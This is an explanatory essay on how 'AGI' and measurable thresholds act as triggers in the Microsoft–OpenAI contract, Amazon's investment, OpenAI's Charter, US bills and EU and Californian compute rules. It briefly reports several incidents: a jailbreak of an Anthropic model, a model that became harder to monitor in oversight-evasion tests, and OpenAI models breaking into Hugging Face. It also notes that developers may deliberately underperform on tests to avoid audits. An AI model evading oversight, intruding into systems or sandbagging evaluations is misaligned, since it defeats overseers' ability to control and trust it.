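|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | Metaculus, with a vote in disputes | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including building a model car | Metaculus | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2042 |
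| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2098 |

Differences in definition don't fully explain the forecast dates. Of the two Metaculus questions, the one with the harder target has the later date, as one would expect. But in the AI Impacts questions, the date for full automation is 56 years later than the date for HLMI, even though full automation should be no harder. The HLMI date also moved from 2047 to 2042 between the two surveys, although the definition stayed the same. Some respondents had probably seen AI improve faster than they expected, and the two surveys may also have reached people with different expectations of AI.

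In their review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions and targets. Their clearest example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because a capability can exist for years before it changes the economy. But they also say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

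Researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether it exists. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought it was impossible. The sample is small, but different predictions about the future can't fully explain a disagreement about whether AGI exists today. Some respondents may have had more experience with the best models, and I suspect that many also interpreted "wide range" and "well-trained person" differently.

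A better test uses an event that leaves little room for interpretation. In 2025, LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent, presumably meaning at least 81 and at most 30. Different views about how much human help is allowed seem unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. The Navier–Stokes problem is on the list, so if mathematicians accept OpenAI's proposed proof, the quarter with the higher estimates will have been closer to the truth.

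Much of the factual disagreement concerns how far AI will speed up AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Most considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers disagreed about when it might happen. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies.

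The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of a similar question. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. When forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18 per cent. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already higher. If so, the two groups disagreed mostly because they had different expectations about what AI would be able to do, and a trial of month-long research projects could narrow the gap without anyone having to define AGI.

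## Contracts and company pledges that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI put the term AGI into a contract in 2019, and until April 2026 it affected who could use OpenAI's technology and who received the income from it. The companies rewrote the clause twice before dropping it.

| Agreement | What AGI would change | Who decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's licence would not cover the system | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
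| 2023 | Microsoft risked losing access to later models | Accounts differ | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, access to research methods and share of revenue would end | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not stated in the announcement |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | None, because fixed dates and a payment cap apply |

### A licence for everything short of AGI

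In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would develop a platform that would "scale to AGI". OpenAI didn't want to cover its costs by building a product, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the deal's AGI condition through almost seven years of company statements.

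The limit made sense because OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, and it could hardly keep that promise if it had already sold AGI to one company.

The public first saw the contract in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract uses the Charter's definition of AGI, but with "system" in the singular. On a strict reading, a collection of narrow programs, one per job, would no longer qualify. The word "most" is no clearer than in the Charter.

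OpenAI later explained that the board of its nonprofit, which then had six members, would decide when it had "attained AGI". VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's statement that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". (IP is intellectual property.)

### A hundred billion dollars in profits

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a very different test for AGI. It would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

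This definition makes more sense as a repayment term than as a description of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early backers' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first of them. If Microsoft keeps its rights until OpenAI's technology can pay those investors in full, it can't lose those rights while its own return is still a distant prospect. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed to make $92 billion from investments of about $13 billion.

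The profit figure can misclassify systems in both directions, though. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at nearly all paid work. It costs $80 billion a year to run, but customers pay only $70 billion for it because rivals sell something similar. The system loses $10 billion a year, so it fails the profit test even though it meets the 2019 definition of AGI. Now suppose a second program only chooses which advertisement each web user sees, and makes a profit of $10 billion a year. After ten years it has earned $100 billion and passes the test, although it doesn't meet the 2019 definition.

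Now suppose the first system's rivals go out of business and OpenAI doubles its price without losing customers. The system then makes $60 billion a year, so it can reach $100 billion in less than two years. It now counts as AGI, although its code is the same.

The reported test also doesn't specify a period for the profits. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* takes the figure to mean annual profits, but The Information wrote about total profits. At $1 billion a year, the advertising program would take a century to reach $100 billion, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as an ability to generate that amount. Judging ability would require a forecast, and the two companies had good reasons to forecast differently.

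It isn't clear how far the profit test replaced the board's own judgement. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) says that either OpenAI's board could declare AGI or the technology could qualify by reaching the profit threshold. Fortune (2025) also reports that, until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. The Information's "only" implies that OpenAI had to meet the profit test in every case. If Ticong is right, the $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft much less than it seemed to.

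### Why the choice of judge mattered so much

A publisher might buy the rights to everything a novelist writes before her first masterpiece. If the novelist decides what counts as a masterpiece, she has every reason to choose her next book, but if the publisher has to agree, it may never accept that any book qualifies.

OpenAI could declare AGI and then keep its best new systems for itself or sell them to someone else. Microsoft would have kept the models it already had, by Ticong's account, but risked losing all later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, so it would have had trouble building a replacement. Microsoft therefore did best if OpenAI never declared AGI.

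Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI planned to do so by releasing an AI coding agent. Programming is one occupation among thousands, so a coding agent would have fit the 2019 definition poorly. But if the board had the sole right to decide, Microsoft's best remedy was probably a lawsuit.

OpenAI never formally declared that it had achieved AGI. It depended on Microsoft's data centres, and by 2025 it wanted Microsoft's support for turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Declaring AGI would have put both the data centres and that support at risk, and a judge might have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. OpenAI could gain more by threatening to declare AGI than by declaring it, as long as Microsoft took the threat seriously.

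### The expert panel

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now cover models built after AGI.

A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and its exclusive rights would last until AGI. It would also have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI earned, say, $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, each year earlier that the panel verified AGI would save OpenAI $10 billion.

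The panel would have prevented OpenAI from freeing itself with an announcement, and Microsoft from holding it back by refusing to agree. Under the published terms, though, only OpenAI could start the process, and it had a small reason not to declare AGI. Until it did, a compute threshold applied to any AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology, and the wording suggests that a declaration would have ended this limit.

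The announcement left out who would choose the experts, how many there would be, whether they had to be unanimous and which definition they would apply. The choice of experts could easily have decided the result. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues think language models already have general intelligence, while Gary Marcus disagrees after looking at much the same evidence. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. With a panel formed this way, billions of dollars might have depended on the third expert's position in an academic dispute.

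The panel's decision could have depended as much on the wording of the test as on who the members were. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. A system that outperformed every desk worker but couldn't clean or cook would easily meet that definition. To judge the same system under the 2019 wording, the panel would first have had to decide whether to count jobs or wages.

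Around that time, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said they would rather aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. They said they would "define what that means" when they got there.

### From a trigger to a calendar

On 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their deal still stood after Amazon had agreed to invest in OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether anyone had achieved it "remains the same", but they did not include the definition.

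Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of new terms, which removed the trigger. Microsoft keeps its licence for models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the cap at $38 billion.

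The new terms don't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the clause no longer applies, and Brockman confirmed this in September when he called AGI a "mission concept" with no contractual effect.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract. That dispute seems to have led the companies to drop the trigger, rather than a conclusion that AGI was undefinable. Still, both companies described the new agreement as more predictable, and it is, because it depends on a date, the end of 2030, that neither company can hasten or delay and that experts don't have to verify.

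The fixed end date for Microsoft's licence protects both companies from a dispute about AGI, but the contract no longer reserves AGI for OpenAI's mission. If OpenAI builds a machine in 2028 that can do nearly all human work, Microsoft will have a licence to use it until 2032, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent.

Fortunately for OpenAI, the October terms no longer applied when Brockman, its president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If they had, lawyers on both sides would have had to consider whether his remark was a declaration of AGI for the panel to verify.

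### Amazon's hidden milestone and a confidential prospectus

Another contract may still depend on AGI. Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion later. GeekWire examined the regulatory filings and found that Amazon could be forced to pay the second part if OpenAI offers shares to the public or reaches a milestone that the companies blacked out in the filings.

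Shortly before Amazon's deal with OpenAI, The Information reported that $35 billion of the investment could depend on a share offering or on OpenAI reaching AGI. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Altman then told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the undisclosed milestone is not AGI.

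That may be right, but his words don't quite rule out AGI as the milestone. He was talking about deals that end at AGI, while this milestone would trigger a payment. If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI has a $35 billion incentive to declare that AGI has arrived, and the public doesn't know who would verify that claim.

The share offering may make the AGI milestone irrelevant. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an offering. Under the Amazon agreement, Amazon must buy all its remaining shares within a set period once OpenAI gives notice of such a filing. OpenAI can then collect the $35 billion without anyone deciding whether AGI exists.

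OpenAI filed its June prospectus confidentially, so outsiders could not check whether it defined AGI, though people buying the shares would want to know what the company is aiming for. At about the same time, Altman published a separate statement in which one of his three big goals was to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Fortune explained AGI to its readers as AI that surpasses humans "at many tasks". That is a much lower standard than "most economically valuable work", and an investor who relied on it might think OpenAI had already built AGI and only needed to distribute it.

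### Musk's attempt to use the clause

Elon Musk tried to use the Microsoft clause in court, although he was not a party to the contract. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In his first lawsuit, in 2024, he claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He withdrew that suit and brought a broader federal case later the same year, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. By then he also owned a competing AI company.

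The claim about GPT-4 looks weak under the 2019 definition. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, so it was hardly "highly autonomous", and it scored only 27 per cent on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised. But OpenAI's lawyers didn't always use that definition. In its counterclaims in the federal case, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", which leaves out autonomy and doesn't specify how much work the system must do. The phrase comes from an introductory summary and doesn't change the contract.

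Musk described a second AGI trigger when he testified in April 2026 about early discussions of adding a for-profit arm to OpenAI. As he remembered it, the for-profit would have a limit on profits and would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A court enforcing that understanding would have had to decide what counts as figuring out AGI, with even less guidance than the 2019 definition provided.

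The court decided neither question. A federal judge sent the case to trial in January (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW). Even a successful appeal might not bring a ruling on GPT-4, since the claims at trial concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity.

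### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a public promise that also depended on AGI. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

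The pledge has an advantage over the Microsoft clause because it would apply before AGI arrived, while slowing down could still help. But this means its trigger depends on forecasting an event that has no agreed definition. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the other project's values were good enough.

The Charter's example works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI has four careful rivals, each with a 20 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent. But no single project has a better-than-even chance, so OpenAI can go on competing with all four, in the sort of race the Charter warns about. The trigger is more likely to apply when one project has pulled well ahead, and by then its rivals may have less reason to neglect safety.

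The pledge also gave OpenAI the opposite incentive from the Microsoft contract. A loose definition of AGI would have helped it escape Microsoft's licence, but a strict one suited it better under the pledge, because rivals would seem further from the goal and OpenAI would not have to help them. While both were in force, OpenAI had a reason to define AGI differently depending on whom it was dealing with.

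Altman published the company's new statement of principles on 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms. It omits the pledge and says instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies can collaborate on safety and still compete, as car makers do when they agree on crash standards. The new text also doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration, so nobody could identify a date on which OpenAI had to start.

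OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the old pledge. Willison wrote a day later that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, and the new principles don't refer to it. But in June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. Altman promised in those principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but he did not explain what had happened to the pledge.

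## AGI and measurable thresholds as triggers in law and safety policy

Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their AGI clause when it became awkward, but a law is harder to change and binds people who never agreed to its wording. Since 2024, American officials and legislators have put AGI and superintelligence into recommendations, bills and an executive order. Yet almost no binding rule for developers today depends on whether a system has reached either. The rules in force depend mostly on how much computing power was used in training and on the company's revenue.

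### What governments have tied to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Its definition of AGI combined two standards: systems had to be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and also better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that matched an ordinary adult at everything would meet the first standard but fail the second. The difference would have had no legal effect, because the spending would begin at once and nothing in the recommendation, including the programme's end, depended on AGI being achieved.

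The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI. The committee must report by the end of January 2027 and closes at the end of that year, whether or not anyone has built AGI by then. This is a sensible way to use a vague term, because members who disagree about what AGI means can still finish the report, and no company's rights depend on how they define it. Elsewhere in the act, Congress regulated models that agencies already use. Intelligence agencies, for example, must track how safe, effective and fair their models are, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

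In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such systems safely, and strong public support for doing so. They didn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, but someone drafting a criminal law would have to.

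Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since tried to draft one. In their first summary, from early September 2026, they proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The main clause of the definition no longer covered systems that only match people. "Most domains" also has the same problem as "most" in OpenAI's Charter. People who break the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids.

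Sanders and Casar's bill bans not only superintelligence but also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics are more specific than the word "superintelligence", but not always specific enough, since a poker program that bluffs also deceives humans. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI covers systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This threshold is the only one of these conditions that a developer can check with any confidence before training begins.

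Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill, S. 2938 of 2025, has a similar design. It defines "artificial superintelligence" but covers only systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, as the bill tracker CongressDocket shows. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the covered systems, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The drafters apparently didn't want coverage to depend on a judgement about superintelligence.

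The White House order of 29 September 2026, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence", defines the term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter point out that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and no penalties. President Trump went further on 28 November, writing that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. That day was also the order's 60-day deadline for his science adviser to propose a new legal definition. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

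The accord that six companies signed the same day has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its commitments don't depend on a company reaching superintelligence. Under the accord, "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It is voluntary, although Arnold & Porter think a signatory that broke its promises could face claims of deceptive practice. If so, the accord may have more legal effect than the order, and courts could apply it without deciding what superintelligence is.

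### What binding rules use instead

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so a model can qualify even if it does most things worse than people do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the models of 2023 general in a similar sense, but European legislators could adopt this definition without agreeing with them about AGI.

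The act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. Developers of models in this class must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since August 2026.

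California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these partly by size, as risks of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Mondaq reports that Illinois's SB 315 was the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, and that California, New York and Illinois all use compute thresholds.

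Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each chip did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for current hardware, the cluster would do $10^{20}$ a second. It would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian one in about 12 days. A company planning to train for several months on a cluster this size therefore knows before it starts that both laws will apply.

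Congress has no equivalent yet. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would also start at $10^{26}$ operations. It would add two tiers based on a developer's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Compute and money therefore determine who is covered, and capability matters later, when developers and their assessors ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) is only partly right in reporting that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

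By late November, Trahan had released a new outline of the bill, under which stricter state laws would survive, but not the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January must start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

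| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | What follows | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumption at $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | A compute threshold | Annual independent audit | Passed in 2026 |
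| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber capability | Voluntary government access before release | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | $10^{26}$ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Published plans, audits, emergency orders | Proposed |

### A specific danger without a stated threshold

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

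Measuring cyber ability directly makes more sense than guessing at it from compute. There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a public list of what the government considers dangerous might help an attacker. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell which models qualify or whether officials treat two companies alike.

About two weeks after the order, the administration went well beyond it. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned the treasury secretary about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify it. The government then imposed export controls. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users, so it took both models offline everywhere. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,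 Frame and Lennett, 2026), officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Nobody in this dispute needed to know whether Fable 5 was AGI. The danger was specific, but the government hadn't said beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would act, or what it would do if someone found one. Dean Ball, who had written much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Replacing "AGI" with "cyber risk" as the trigger doesn't help much if officials can still set the threshold after the event.

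### Two labels on one model

Astra received two labels in the first week of September 2026. OpenAI designated it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Two days later, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. Because the Critical requirement can apply to a model that no customer has used, OpenAI had to act before it was sure whether Astra had reached that level. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI had also slowed the model's release and restricted access to it.

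Brockman's statement changed no known duty. Microsoft's AGI clause had already been removed in April. The European and Californian rules apply to Astra because of its generality, its training compute and OpenAI's revenue, regardless of how Brockman describes it. The possible exception is the undisclosed milestone in Amazon's investment agreement, but Altman's remarks suggest that this milestone isn't AGI.

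The statement could have mattered a great deal under the first version of the Sanders–Casar ban. A prosecutor who had to prove that Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks could have quoted OpenAI's president saying "I do think we're there". The company's lawyers would presumably have answered that he was speaking personally, and executives would soon have stopped holding such briefings.

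"Critical" is still a label that OpenAI wrote and can amend, and it covers only one danger. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was harder to monitor than before in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A model's cyber level would not change if it became much harder to supervise but no better at finding software flaws.

### Five tests of a trigger

A blood-alcohol limit is a good trigger for five reasons. The law sets the number before anyone drives. A machine can measure it, and the officer using the machine doesn't profit from the result. The police can stop a driver who is over the limit before there is a crash. The driver also knows what the penalty will be. The table applies the same five tests to AGI, California's compute threshold and OpenAI's Critical cyber level.

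| Test | AGI | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined beforehand? | Only if the parties choose a definition | Yes, as a number | Yes, in words that need some judgement |
| Observable? | No agreed test | Yes, from the developer's records | Partly, through tests whose results depend on tools and effort |
| Judged by someone without a stake? | Usually announced by the developer or its suppliers | The developer counts, but a regulator can check the records | No, OpenAI judges its own models |
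| Reached before the harm? | Unknown, since a dangerous ability may come first | Yes for very large models, but a smaller dangerous one may never reach it | Yes, if the developer tests early enough |
| Tied to a stated consequence? | None known in force | Yes, publication and reporting duties | Yes, safeguards during development and before release |

A contract could reduce most of the problems with using AGI as a trigger by specifying a test, an assessor and a payment. Those terms would then define the trigger, so the drafters could replace "AGI" with any other label without changing how the agreement works. The only difference would be that people would stop arguing about whether the test captured the meaning of the word.

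The compute threshold's only weakness is its loose connection with harm. Compute is a proxy for ability, and ability is only a rough guide to danger, because the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on the controls around it.

The capability threshold measures something much closer to the danger, but applying it requires a better assessor. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire independent verification organisations. The government would license these assessors and could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Developers would still choose their assessors, as companies choose their accountants,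 so an assessor that refers too many models may lose clients. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, since the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the assessors are independent.

Capability thresholds can also take effect too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI didn't designate any model Critical until Astra in September. A threshold can't prevent harm that happens while the company is still finding out what its model can do. In August, OpenAI decided to act because it "could not rule out" the Critical level, which was better than waiting for proof but too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

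### A rule set at 90 per cent

Suppose a legislature decides that ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, is the best available sign of AGI. It forbids developers to release any model that scores at least 90 per cent until an outside auditor has examined it. The rule has a numerical threshold, a public test and a consequence, and ARC Prize can run the games without any stake in whether OpenAI can release its model.

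Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's. OpenAI could therefore release it at once or would have to wait for an audit, depending on the harness, which the law doesn't specify. Changing the model's reasoning effort wouldn't resolve this, because only the harness moved its score across the threshold. Both scores are accurate, so OpenAI could cite the lower one to avoid an audit and the higher one to market the model.

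The legislature could amend the rule to name the standard harness. That would make clear which score counts, but Astra would not need an audit, even though OpenAI designed the context features that produced its higher score. Alternatively, the legislature could count the best score anyone gets with any harness. A model could then cross the line after release without changing, as Claude Opus 5 would have done when Nvidia added memory and tools to it. Anthropic could have released the model legally and then found that, because of Nvidia's work, it should have had an audit. The legislature would also need to decide what happens to a model already on sale.

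Which version is better depends on why the legislature wants a trigger. If it is worried about misuse, it should probably count the best score, because a criminal will use whatever software works. If it is offering a prize or releasing a payment, it should require a fixed harness, because the developer will otherwise keep adjusting the harness until the model passes. A developer that wants the prize will try hard on the test, but one that wants to avoid an audit has a reason to run it badly, so an auditor needs access to the model and time to get its best performance.

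Even if it were perfectly drafted, the rule would apply to the wrong models. It could delay a system that learns unfamiliar games well but can't break into a computer, while allowing the immediate release of one that is expert at hacking but mediocre at games. Hacking tests depend on the harness too, but they at least measure the ability that the safeguards are meant to address.

### What the numbers miss

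Compute thresholds become less reliable over time. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025, was built on a model whose training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, based on the model size and amount of training data given in the company's technical report. That is less than a third of the European threshold and about 3 per cent of the Californian one. The Commission could still designate such a model, but a law that relied only on a compute threshold would not cover it.

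As training methods improve, capable models more often fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would take about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, and the new model would not count as a frontier model under California's law. It would still exceed the European threshold, but an equally capable model trained a year later would not. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford to train models that exceed the thresholds but are no longer remarkable, and the laws then cover developers they don't need to.

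The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it, with a review at least every two years. Raising it would protect smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, which is a reasonable aim. But the same clause requires the official to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. Two years between reviews is also fairly long for this field. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes a three-year bar on state AI laws, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

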